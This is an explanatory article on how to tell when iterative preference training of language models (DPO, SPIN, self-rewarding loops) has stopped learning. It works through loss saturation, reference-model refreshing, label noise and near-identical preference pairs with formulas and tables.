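# How to tell when iterative preference training has stopped learning

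## How repeated preference training works, and what it means for it to stop learning

Preference training is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons. Each comparison has two responses to the same prompt and a label marking one as better, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In iterative preference training, developers repeat the stage several times, and the model itself writes responses for each new set of comparisons. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as a closed loop of acquiring data, selecting from it and training on it, with an evaluation layer running alongside. The paper counts a loop as self-improvement even if its judges come from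 outside, provided it needs no continuing human labour.

Developers often end iterative preference training when the scores level off. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trained a model to put another model's internal activations into words, allowed up to six rounds and stopped early once the validation gain between consecutive rounds became small. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it treats a plateau as the end of learning, and scores can level off for several reasons, some of them fixable.

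### One round, step by step

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a few thousand examples. A separate, unchanging model supplied new prompts. The current iterate, π_t, produced four responses to each prompt by random sampling, then scored each response out of 5 against a written rubric. Because the scores varied between attempts, the researchers averaged three scores for each response. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one; pairs with equal scores were discarded.

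The first round of preference training had 3,964 pairs, and the second had 6,942. Training ran in batches of 16, so one pass over the first set took about 248 weight updates. The trained model is the next iterate, π_{t+1}, which generates and scores the responses for the following round.

### Where the pairs come from

Many runs take their labels from outside the model. An external reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, can score the responses, and a simple checker is enough for tasks with a definite answer. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 worked solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school math problems, compared the final answers with the known ones, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. Such a checker applies the same standard in every round, but it yields no pairs for problems that the model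 always solves or never solves. For problems the model never solved, the researchers added the human-written solution to the correct set. For those it always solved, they sampled more randomly in later rounds, hoping to get enough wrong answers.

The argument for letting a model judge itself is that a frozen reward model cannot improve during training, which limits what the trained model can learn. Yuan and colleagues wanted the model's judging to improve along with its writing. The worry is that mistakes in judging and mistakes in writing now come from the same model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies the simplest version of the idea theoretically, scoring each response by its log-probability under the current model. Training therefore moves probability toward responses that were already probable.

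A third source of preference labels needs no judge. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reuses the demonstrations from supervised fine-tuning, which in these experiments had been written by OpenAI's models. Its method, SPIN, always labels the demonstration as chosen and the model's own answer to the same prompt as rejected. One prompt asks how commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration mentions buses and includes a disclaimer about lacking current data, while the model's answer gives exact percentages, probably invented. The label depends only on where a response came from, so nobody checks that the demonstration is better. Under the paper's convergence theorem, training stops changing the model only when the distribution of its answers matches that of the demonstrations.

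SPIN trains on the same loss as the other two approaches when it uses the usual loss function (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *NeMo-Aligner*).

### The loss, with one pair worked through

That loss is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy, the reference model π_ref. For a prompt x and a response y, the log-ratio is

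log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x).

A log-ratio of +2 means that the response is now e², or about 7.4, times as probable as under the reference model. The margin Δ of a pair is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's log-ratio. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The coefficient β is a setting that the developer picks; both Yuan's and Pang's teams used 0.1.

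The formula comes from an older objective, which is to maximise average reward minus β times the model's KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution is from the reference model's. It is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the trained model, and is zero only when the two models are identical. The best model under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for r gives β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted, leaving βΔ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, the probability that a judge picks one response over another is σ of the reward difference. So σ(βΔ) is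 the probability that the model implicitly assigns to the label, and the loss rises as this probability falls.

If a judge would pick the chosen response 62% of the time, the average loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.62, which at β = 0.1 means a margin Δ of about 5. If the judge would pick it every time, no finite margin minimizes the loss, so the margin keeps growing.

The table follows one invented pair at β = 0.1.

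| State of the pair | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin Δ | Scaled margin βΔ | Loss | Loss weight σ(−βΔ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| After some training | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| After long training | +10 | −30 | 40 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| After long training, chosen response less probable | −10 | −50 | 40 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

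The last two rows have the same loss because the formula uses only the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios. Yet the chosen response has become about 22,000 times more probable than under the reference model in one row, and about 22,000 times less probable in the other.

### Three factors in every update

Training changes the weights by following the gradient of the loss downhill. For one pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient as

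−β × σ(−βΔ) × [∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x)],

where ∇log π is the direction in the space of weights that raises a response's log-probability fastest. A step against this gradient pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. Since the three factors multiply, learning from a pair stops when any one of them is close enough to zero.

β does not fade during a run, but a bad setting can starve it. At zero margin, β times the loss weight is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.5 for β = 1, so the larger value starts ten times stronger. By a margin of 5 the order has reversed, with 0.038 against 0.007. A very small β gives weak gradients from the outset, and a large one uses up the loss weight after little movement.

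The loss weight σ(−βΔ) starts at one half and shrinks as the model fits the pair. The bracketed term depends on the two responses. Their gradients nearly cancel when the texts are almost the same, and the update is exactly zero when they are identical, whatever the loss weight. Even when the product of all three factors is large enough to learn from, the optimizer or the number format that stores the weights can keep it from changing them.

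### A fixed or a refreshed reference model

The developer can keep the initial model as π_ref throughout training or replace it with the latest model at the start of each round. SPIN and Pang's method both replace it each round. So does *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains for two rounds and uses the model from round one both to generate the new pairs and as the reference model.

Refreshing the reference model restores the gradient by returning every log-ratio to zero, so every pair begins the round with a loss of 0.693 and a loss weight of one half. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, find that gradients decay as the trained model drifts away from a frozen reference model. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives the same reason for refreshing at each stage of a curriculum.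 A related stall occurs in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the accumulated KL penalty from a fixed reference model can dominate the objective after a few hundred steps, and the ProRL method resets the reference model for that reason.

Refreshing the reference model each round weakens the anchor to the initial model. If the reward r stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, T refreshed rounds multiply the initial probabilities by exp(Tr/β). A single run with β/T would do the same, so four rounds at β = 0.1 allow as much drift as one round at β = 0.025. Errors also carry over, because a model distorted by noisy labels becomes the reference for the next round, as *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses the whole range between a fixed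 and a fully refreshed reference, mostly for a close relative of DPO. It finds that full refreshing can lead to endless oscillation or to a model that puts all its probability on one response, and that partial anchoring to a fixed model makes the process steadier.

Experiments on the choice of reference model often change the starting point too, so their results need careful reading. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), personality traits built up over cycles when each cycle continued from the latest model, but not when each restarted from the initial model. In both designs, each cycle used the model it started from as its reference, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the starting point or the reference model mattered.

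When the reference model is refreshed each round, the logged margin measures only how far the model has moved in the current round. When the reference model is fixed, the margin includes all movement since training began, so new pairs can start far from zero.

### Four situations behind one flat curve

When the scores of successive iterates stop rising, the model may have reached the optimum of its signal, where no change it can make would score higher with the judge. This is a real plateau, but only with respect to that judge. *ImProver 2* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites formal mathematical proofs to make them shorter or more modular, interprets its later rounds in roughly this way, saying that the model had absorbed the most common and productive rewrites. But it also reports that later rounds seemed to offer fewer new improvements and narrower or noisier examples, which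 would fit just as well with a dwindling supply of useful preference pairs.

The training signal can run out while the optimum is still far off. Chen, Deng and colleagues kept training on the pairs from SPIN's first round for more epochs (passes over the data). Most of the gain came in the first two epochs, after which the score was nearly level. Fresh pairs from the new iterate then raised the score higher than any amount of extra training on the old pairs had, so the model still had room to improve. Margins can also appear to plateau early. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) attributes this apparent plateau to the shrinking sigmoid, noise, a decaying learning rate and the finite length of training, rather than to an equilibrium.

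Alternatively, the model may keep changing without making progress. For example, among three responses, A may usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A. A model that mostly writes C will then shift toward B, then toward A, then back to C. Chen, He and colleagues prove that a fully refreshed loop never settles in this case. Each iterate beats its predecessor, but every iterate wins exactly half the time against a fixed opponent that writes the three equally often. It is less clear how often real runs cycle like this. The researchers built preference tables from human ratings, and of those they kept for their simulations, 118 contained cycles and 4,924 had a consistent order. They picked a rating criterion at random for each pair, which makes cycles more likely.

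Finally, the model may be improving even though the evaluation doesn't show it. Yuan and colleagues compared iterates on 256 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, showed each pair of answers in both orders, and counted a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. About 40% of the prompts were ties between their last two iterates, leaving about 154 with a clear winner. That was enough to detect the wide gap they found, but too few to distinguish a gain of two or three points from noise.

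Training loss can fall in all four situations, because it measures only how well the model separates the training pairs, relative to the reference model. A large model at the signal's optimum can still lower the loss by memorising accidental labels in a finite set of pairs. If the signal has gone, the low loss may be the reason, because the weight the loss gives each pair shrinks as the loss falls. A circling model still fits each round's pairs, as does a model with unmeasured gains. Pang and colleagues recorded a poor result despite healthy-looking training curves. Under plain DPO, the margin kept growing while the chosen solutions became less probable, and test accuracy reached 61.8%. Training on the same pairs with an added term that directly raises the probability of the chosen solutions gave 73.1%.

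## Saturated margins and the shrinking weight of fitted pairs

DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by its loss weight, σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the pair's margin, so a pair that the model already fits well has little further effect on training. A run is saturated when most of its pairs are in this state. Saturation is easier to calculate than other ways a run can lose its training signal, because a pair's weight depends only on its margin.

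### How quickly the weight falls

Suppose β = 0.1 and a pair starts with a margin Δ of zero. Each update widens the margin, which raises the implied probability of the label, σ(βΔ). The loss weight is one minus that probability, so it falls by the same amount, and the pair's next update is smaller.

| Margin Δ | Scaled margin βΔ | Implied probability of the label | Loss weight σ(−βΔ) | Weight as a share of its starting value |
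|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 54% |
| 30 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 1.3% |

At β = 0.1, once the margin passes about 30, the weight is close to e^(−βΔ), and every further 10 units divide it by about 2.7. With a smaller β, the weight falls more slowly as the margin grows, but the gradients are weaker at the start of training. At β = 0.01, a margin of 50 still leaves a weight of 0.378.

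In *Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization*, Wang (2026) attributes premature plateaus to this exponential decay and proposes a quadratic loss whose gradient doesn't saturate. The experiments compare this loss with reinforcement learning methods, so they don't show whether it would get a saturated DPO run learning again.

### The margin equation

Xu and colleagues turn the slowdown into an equation by imagining a model that can give only two responses, the chosen one and the rejected one. The model has a score (logit) for each, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With a learning rate η, gradient descent raises the chosen score at the rate ηβσ(−βΔ) and lowers the rejected score at the same rate. The margin grows at the sum of the two. Choosing a unit of time that absorbs the factor 2η gives

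dΔ/dt = βσ(−βΔ) = β/(1 + e^(βΔ)).

Writing u = e^(βΔ) turns this into du/dt = β²u/(1 + u), which integrates to

u + log u = β²t + C.

Since log u soon becomes negligible next to u, the margin approaches (1/β) log(β²t). It keeps growing, but at β = 0.1 each doubling of the training time adds only about 7 units. Starting from zero, the margin reaches 10 after 272 units of time, 30 after about 2,200 and 50 after about 15,200.

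IPO, a close relative of DPO, replaces the sigmoid loss with a squared one, (Δ − 1/(2τ))², where Δ is the margin and τ sets the strength of regularisation. In the scaling that Xu and colleagues use, dΔ/dt = τ − 2τ²Δ, so the margin approaches its target of 1/(2τ) exponentially, and the loss pulls it back if it overshoots. A flat margin in an IPO log may therefore mean that the pairs have reached this target, whereas DPO with clean labels has no such target.

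To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 500 competition mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. After 2,000 steps, the DPO margin was 1,540, while the IPO margin stayed near the predicted 5. Six other models showed the same pattern, with DPO margins between 204 and 629. The exact values depend heavily on the random seed. At step 1,000, four DPO runs with different seeds had margins of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219. When the researchers varied τ, the IPO margins differed from 1/(2τ) by 33% on average, mostly because one run settled at 4.9 instead of 2.5.

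The logarithmic curve fitted the DPO margins fairly well (R² = 0.85), but only with free constants. Taken literally, the equation can't produce margins this large in any feasible run, because at β = 0.1 a pair with a margin of 1,540 has a loss weight of about 10⁻⁶⁷. Some of the growth presumably came from other pairs, since all pairs share the same parameters, and some from the optimizer, Adam, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients. Xu and colleagues treat Adam as rescaling time in the equation. Under that treatment, the contrast between unbounded and bounded margins remains, but growth per training step need not follow log t. A rising average margin is therefore weak evidence that the fitted pairs still contribute anything.

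### Noisy labels give DPO a resting point

Suppose that a fraction ε of the labels point the wrong way. The correct labels push the margin up with weight σ(−βΔ), and the wrong ones push it down with weight σ(βΔ). On average,

dΔ/dt = β[(1 − ε)σ(−βΔ) − εσ(βΔ)].

The two pushes cancel when e^(βΔ) = (1 − ε)/ε, so the margin comes to rest at

Δ* = (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε).

With DPO, any amount of label noise makes the margin settle at a finite value instead of growing indefinitely. With β = 0.1 and 5% of labels flipped, that value is about 29. With IPO, the target margin is already finite, and flipping a fraction ε of the labels only moves it to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ). At τ = 0.1, 5% noise lowers the target from 5 to 4.5.

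On the 500 problems, the DPO margin was 1,041 with clean labels and 114, 97 and 64 with 5%, 10% and 20% of them flipped. The formula gives 29, 22 and 14 for the three noisy runs. Xu and colleagues then used the clean run to estimate an effective β, which was smaller than the real one by a factor of 4.4 and raises the predictions to about 130, 97 and 61. This one factor from clean data brings the predictions close to all three noisy results, which is decent support for the shape of the formula. But the factor was about 1.9 on a larger dataset, and the researchers can't yet predict it.

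A second test used label smoothing, which gives the reversed label a small weight ε in every pair and so has the same average effect as flipping labels. The researchers applied it to SimPO, a loss without a reference model, and trained on 60,000 pairs for 5,000 steps. As predicted, margins fell steadily as ε rose, from 1,605 at ε = 0.01 to 341 at ε = 0.2. But the margin at ε = 0.05 was 832 rather than the predicted 29, and it's unclear whether the margins had settled. For the unsmoothed run, the paper reports only that the margin passed 500 and was still growing. Several smoothed runs also passed 500.

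The final margin had little effect on quality. Preference accuracy stayed between 49% and 52% at every level of smoothing. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, smoothing raised SimPO's score on three models, by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points, but lowered DPO's on all three, by about one point on average. Smoothing kept DPO's weights from vanishing by giving the margin a finite value to settle at, but it didn't produce a better model in these runs.

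### Convergence and saturation

The loss weights are not zero when the margin stops moving. With 5% of labels flipped, each correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.05 and each flipped pair a weight of 0.95. There are 19 correctly labelled pairs for each flipped one, so their opposing effects on the margin cancel.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a more general result. In one small gradient step, the change in a response's log-ratio is proportional to the gap between the true probability that the response wins its comparisons and the probability implied by the current model. If the two match, the expected update is zero and training has converged, because the model has learned what it can about the judge from these comparisons. The update is also zero for a response that never appears in the data,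 whatever its quality.

The same researchers show that with a finite dataset, training fits the observed share of wins instead of the true one. A sampled response often appears in only one pair. If it won that comparison, its observed share is 100%, even if the judge would pick it only 80% of the time in repeated comparisons. The model's implied probability can approach 100% but never reach it, so the updates keep shrinking but never reach zero. This saturation can push the model well past the judge's real preferences.

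The average loss weight helps distinguish a model that has learned how often the judge prefers each response from a saturated model that has memorised one label per pair. For a judge who picks one response 80% of the time, the expected gradient vanishes at a margin of about 14. The average loss weight there is 0.32, because four fifths of the labels have a weight of 0.2 and the rest have 0.8. The saturated model would have an average weight near zero on its training pairs. With an exact checker, this distinction no longer applies, because the correct answer wins every time.

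The theorem assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately. In a real language model, the probabilities of similar responses move together. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on many pairs at once, many of the chosen responses became less probable.

### What refreshing the reference model changes

Refreshing the reference model resets every margin to zero and every loss weight to one half, so saturation doesn't carry over from one round to the next. Within a round, if the weights collapse in the first tenth of the steps, the rest still achieve little. But if a refreshed run makes no progress even in the opening steps of a new round, the cause must be something other than saturation, such as pairs too similar to give a useful gradient.

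With a fixed reference, saturation can carry over from one round to the next. A reused pair starts the new round with its old margin and small weight, and a new pair that resembles old ones may also start with a large margin. Other new pairs can start with a negative margin, which gives them a weight above one half. The developer can check which case applies by computing the new pairs' loss weights before the first update.

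A fixed reference can also stall training on a pair before the model prefers the chosen response. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 60 units higher than the chosen one. Once training has built up a margin of 40 relative to the reference, the loss weight at β = 0.1 is only 0.018, yet the model still favours the rejected response by 20 units. Refreshing the reference restores the weight, so training can continue toward reversing that preference.

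Xu and colleagues tested refreshing the reference model on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which they trained on pairs of its own solutions. They measured preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the correct solution the higher probability. With a frozen reference, the best accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Refreshing every 2,000 steps raised it to 68%, and refreshing every 200 steps raised it to 73%, while SimPO reached 75%.

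In this case the restored weight kept the model changing and also improved its ranking of solutions. But preference accuracy doesn't measure whether the model then wrote more correct solutions. Removing the anchor also has the drawback that the model can drift further from its starting point. In another of their experiments, SimPO moved the model 82 times as far from its initial state as DPO with a frozen reference did.

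A refresh is most useful when the next data differ from the last. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* trains on 5,000 easy pairs, then 9,000 medium and 7,000 hard ones. Because of its refreshes, the hard pairs start at a weight of one half even though the model has already trained on 14,000 easier ones.

### Where the remaining gradient goes

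Pairs saturate at different rates. Take 100 pairs at β = 0.1, of which 90 have a margin of 50 and 10 have a margin of zero. The 90 fitted pairs have a combined weight of 0.6 and the 10 hard ones a combined weight of 5, so a tenth of the data supplies about 89% of the total. Xu and colleagues call this gradient concentration. The effect is strongest for mislabelled pairs. If a pair's label is flipped but the model still ranks the two responses correctly, the margin is negative. At a margin of −30 the pair's weight is 0.95, about twenty times that of a correctly labelled pair at +30. Late in a run, much of the remaining change in the model may therefore come from fitting labelling errors.

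All pairs share the model's parameters, so an update for a hard pair also changes the margins of fitted ones. The change in pair j's margin is the sum, over all pairs i, of pair i's loss weight times the overlap between the two pairs' gradients. Where the overlap is negative, learning the hard pair lowers the fitted pair's margin. The fitted pair's loss weight then increases, which eventually raises the margin again.

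The researchers looked for such reversals by following 50 training pairs and counting those whose margin rose above 100 and later fell below it. They varied a factor γ that scales the rejected response's log-ratio, with γ = 1 giving ordinary DPO. In theory a higher γ concentrates the gradient faster, which ought to mean more reversals. The counts followed no such order:

| γ | Reversals among 50 pairs, harder problems (MATH) | Final accuracy on those pairs | Reversals among 50 pairs, easier problems (GSM8K) | Final accuracy on those pairs |
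|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 47 | 91% | 44 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 98% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 42 | 92% | 0 | 100% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 98% | 1 | 100% |

Concentration follows from the loss weights. The evidence that it damages what the model has already learned is weaker, since 44 of the 50 easier pairs reversed in one run without any loss of accuracy. The paper acknowledges that its explanation doesn't fully account for the pattern. Across seeds, ordinary DPO on the harder problems ended between 82% and 98%.

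### Averaging the weight correctly

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, warn that to measure saturation, the weight must be computed for each pair and then averaged. The sigmoid is nonlinear, so averaging the margins first gives a different answer when margins vary. If half the pairs have a margin of zero and half have a margin of 100, the average weight at β = 0.1 is 0.25. The average margin is 50, which corresponds to a weight of 0.0067. A developer who judges saturation by the average reward margin in the training log would conclude that learning had almost stopped, even though half the pairs still had their full starting weight.

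Per-pair saturation varies a great deal between training runs. Mouiche and Bahi found that over the first 4,500 training examples, the average gradient coefficient (β times the loss weight) fell by 67.6% for a small Qwen model on one dataset, but by only 3.7% for LLaMA-7B on another.

### Holding the weight up on purpose

If saturation is what stops a run, keeping the weight high should help. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, test this with a feedback controller. The controller takes the mean margin m of each batch and updates β by the rule

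new β = β × exp(−η(βm − z*)),

where z* is the target for the scaled margin and η sets how fast the controller reacts. If the scaled margin is above target, β goes down. With z* = 0.4 the controller aims for a loss weight of about 0.40, so β settles near 0.01 when the mean margin is 40 and near 0.005 when it is 80. The weight it tracks comes from the mean margin, so it differs from the per-pair average that Mouiche and Bahi recommend.

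The researchers measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The controller raised the win rate from 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama3-8B and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3-8B. Schedules that moved β between the same two endpoints without feedback reached at most 20.3% on the Llama model. The standard errors are about one point, so the gains over plain DPO are probably real.

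It is less clear that the gains came from preventing saturation. Plain DPO on Llama ended with a weight of 0.34, so it had lost only about a third of its starting value. Nor did a higher weight reliably give a better model:

| Weight held by the controller | Llama3-8B win rate | Qwen3-8B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.3% | 18.6% |
| 0.43 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.41 | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.40 | 22.7% | 18.9% |
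| 0.38 | 20.7% | 17.8% |
| 0.33 | 19.5% | 13.7% |

At the highest weight, the Llama model scored below the 6.8% it had reached before preference training. One possible reason is that the controller keeps the weight up by cutting β, which also loosens the tie to the reference model. Cutting β can even shrink the gradient. At a margin of 80, a fixed β of 0.01 multiplies the gradient by 0.0031, while the controller's smaller β and higher weight together multiply it by 0.0020. Qu and colleagues measured smaller gradients with the controller on, averaging 73 compared with 90 for plain DPO.

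Their tests of different starting values are also ambiguous. Starting from β = 0.1, plain DPO scored 8.7% and the controlled version 19.1%, but plain DPO with β fixed at 0.01 scored 19.2%, so a developer could have gained as much by choosing a smaller β. A follow-up provides better evidence. The researchers raised the target weight to make up for weight lost early in training, which brought the run that started at β = 0.1 up to 21.1% and one that started at 0.8 from 15.2% to 19.7%.

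The improvement may be limited to open-ended chat. Across six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, the controlled Llama model averaged 65.5% and the DPO Llama model 65.7%. Both Qwen models averaged 74.1%.

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, slows saturation by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the response becomes less probable. Suppose the rejected log-ratio is −50 and the chosen one is zero. A gate of 0.5 cuts the effective margin from 50 to 25, and at β = 0.1 the loss weight rises from 0.0067 to 0.076. For Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the Anthropic-HH dataset of human preferences, the average gradient coefficient fell by 24.8% with the gate and by 43.5% without it. The gate slowed the decline in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

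The paper cautions that slower saturation doesn't by itself make a stronger gate preferable, and it offers little evidence about answer quality. The researchers compared gated and ungated models on 30 prompts, asking GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 which answer was closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time in all 32 comparisons, but with only 30 prompts, each figure has a standard error of around nine percentage points. The comparisons also included LLaMA-7B trained on Anthropic-HH, where the gate had only reduced the saturation rate from 3.7% to about 3%. If the gated LLaMA models did write better answers, slower saturation is unlikely to be the reason.

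## Preference pairs that no longer carry a usable difference

At the start of a round with a refreshed reference model, every pair has a margin of zero and a loss weight of one half, but the model may learn nothing. If the chosen and rejected responses are nearly the same, their gradients almost cancel. If the responses differ but the labels are little better than chance, each pair still has a large gradient, but the gradients cancel when averaged across pairs. In both cases, the loss on fresh pairs stays near 0.693 and the loss weights give no sign of a problem.

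### How similar responses shrink the gradient

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, prove a bound on the gradient of a pair. They suppose that each response corresponds to a vector h, its latent representation inside the model. Then

‖∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x)‖ ≤ C × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖.

The proof uses the straight line from one vector to the other. C is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes along that line, so the total change can't exceed C times the line's length. If the two vectors converge while C stays bounded, the difference between the gradients goes to zero, and so does the DPO update.

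The researchers argue that self-rewarding training makes the last-layer feature vectors of chosen and rejected responses more similar. The current model writes both responses in each pair, so as it improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones. The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B for four rounds and used GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge to score the chosen and rejected responses from every round. The gap between the scores shrank by a factor of nine, and the cosine similarity between the vectors rose.

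Using one outside judge for all rounds rules out the possibility that the model had become a less discriminating judge of its own work, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling effect. The rubric has only five points, so two good answers can differ and still get the same score.

The pairs also remained useful despite a ninefold drop in the difference between their responses. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in every round, and it rose more in the fourth (2.6 points) than in the third (1.4 points). Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts, fell from 9.4 to 8.8 in the last round, which is within the margin of error.

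A margin near zero can't serve as a diagnostic, though Wang and colleagues also list it as a symptom. Every refreshed round starts with a margin near zero, however different the responses are.

### What the similarity measurement captures

The theorem is about the distance between two vectors, whereas cosine similarity compares only their directions. A vector and its double have a cosine similarity of 1 but may lie far apart. Even for vectors of length one, the relation is not proportional:

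distance = √(2(1 − cosine)).

When cosine similarity rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the distance falls from 0.45 to 0.14, so about a third of the distance remains even though the similarity looks almost perfect.

The proof also assumes that h, the map from responses to vectors, is one-to-one and doesn't depend on the weights being trained. In a transformer, those weights produce the last-layer features, so training changes the map. C can also change from round to round. The proof shows only that C is finite for any given pair, so a smaller distance in round four doesn't guarantee a smaller gradient than in round one.

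Two 200-token solutions to a math problem that differ only in the final number would have almost the same features when averaged over all tokens, but the pair still gives a precise training signal. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradients of the 199 shared tokens cancel exactly. Only the gradient at the last token remains, and it raises the probability of the right number and lowers that of the wrong one.

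Cosine similarity takes little compute, but it is best treated as a warning. Dividing the norm of each pair's gradient by β times the loss weight gives a direct measurement of the norm of the difference that the theorem bounds. Doing this for a few hundred pairs per round would show whether the difference has collapsed. Wang and colleagues report no such measurement, so their evidence for a vanishing gradient is indirect.

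### Taking the two responses from different models

Their remedy is to look for worse rejected responses from an earlier model and better chosen responses from a later one. For each prompt, the current model and the initial model each write seven responses, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's own highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one. The rejected response is the initial model's lowest-scoring one, unless the current model wrote one that scored as low or lower. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses to each prompt. The best of these replaces the chosen response if it scores higher. The researchers then discard the temporary model and train the current model on the updated pairs.

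Each round of this method trains two models, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. They also tested the older rejected responses without the future model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama3.1-8B, which scored 5.96% before preference training.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 10.99% | 15.71% | 17.08% | 19.69% |
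| Rejected responses from the initial model | 11.61% | 19.69% | 27.20% | 29.06% |
| Both changes | 19.07% | 29.44% | – | – |

The full method reached a win rate of 29.44%, against 19.69% for the baseline. Most of the difference remains after correcting for answer length (27.94% against 19.92%). With 805 questions, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the improvement is too large to be sampling noise in the evaluation.

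The middle row is the best evidence for the explanation. In round 1 the current model is the initial model, so taking rejected responses from the initial model should change little, and the two scores are nearly equal. The advantage appears only in later rounds, once the two models have diverged. Adding the future model raises the final win rate by less than half a point (2.2 points after length correction), but takes half as many rounds.

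Results on other models were uneven. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose from 18.14% to 35.90%, but Llama3.1-70B's rose only from 32.91% to 33.66%. A wide gap is not valuable in itself. Once the model has stopped writing the kind of answer the initial model wrote, making such answers even less likely may do little for the answers it writes now.

### SPIN's signal near its fixed point

SPIN always prefers a demonstration to the model's own answer, so its signal depends on how far apart the demonstrations and the model are. For each response y, let a(y) be its log-probability under the demonstrations' distribution minus its log-probability under the current model. If the model moves a small fraction s of the way toward the demonstrations, so that each response's log-ratio is s × a(y) plus a constant that cancels within a pair, the margin is s times the difference in a between the demonstration and the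 model's answer.

At s = 0 the loss weight is one half, so the loss changes at the rate of −β/2 times the average of that difference. The average of a(y) over demonstrations is, by definition, the KL divergence of the data from the model. The average of −a(y) over the model's own answers is the KL divergence in the other direction. The initial slope is therefore

−(β/2) × [KL(data‖model) + KL(model‖data)].

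Chen and colleagues obtain the same sum in their convergence proof, where they vary the coefficient that corresponds to β. Both divergences and the slope are zero when the model matches the data.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the demonstrations give A 80% of the time and B 20%. If the model gives each answer half the time, the two divergences sum to 0.416. If it gives A 70% of the time, they sum to 0.054, about an eighth as much. The slope is measured over the whole remaining path to the data, so it shrinks faster than the gradient with respect to the weights. The gradient with respect to the model's score for A is proportional to the gap in probability, which falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

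When the model also gives A 80% of the time, the average gradient is zero, but many pairs still contain two different responses. In 16% of pairs the demonstration is A and the model's answer is B, and in another 16% it is the reverse. Each of these pairs has a loss weight of one half and an ordinary gradient, but the gradients of the two groups cancel. SPIN can therefore be at its fixed point even when the responses in a pair differ.

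The scores in the original experiments are consistent with this, rising by 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points over four rounds. But Chen and colleagues also cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised β from 0.1 to 5 for the final round. Both changes can slow learning, so the shrinking gains don't show that the model had nearly matched the demonstrations.

### Adding a third response

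Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, criticise SPIN because its loss for a pair is constant when the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, so every model scores equally well on that pair. They argue that this makes later rounds unstable.

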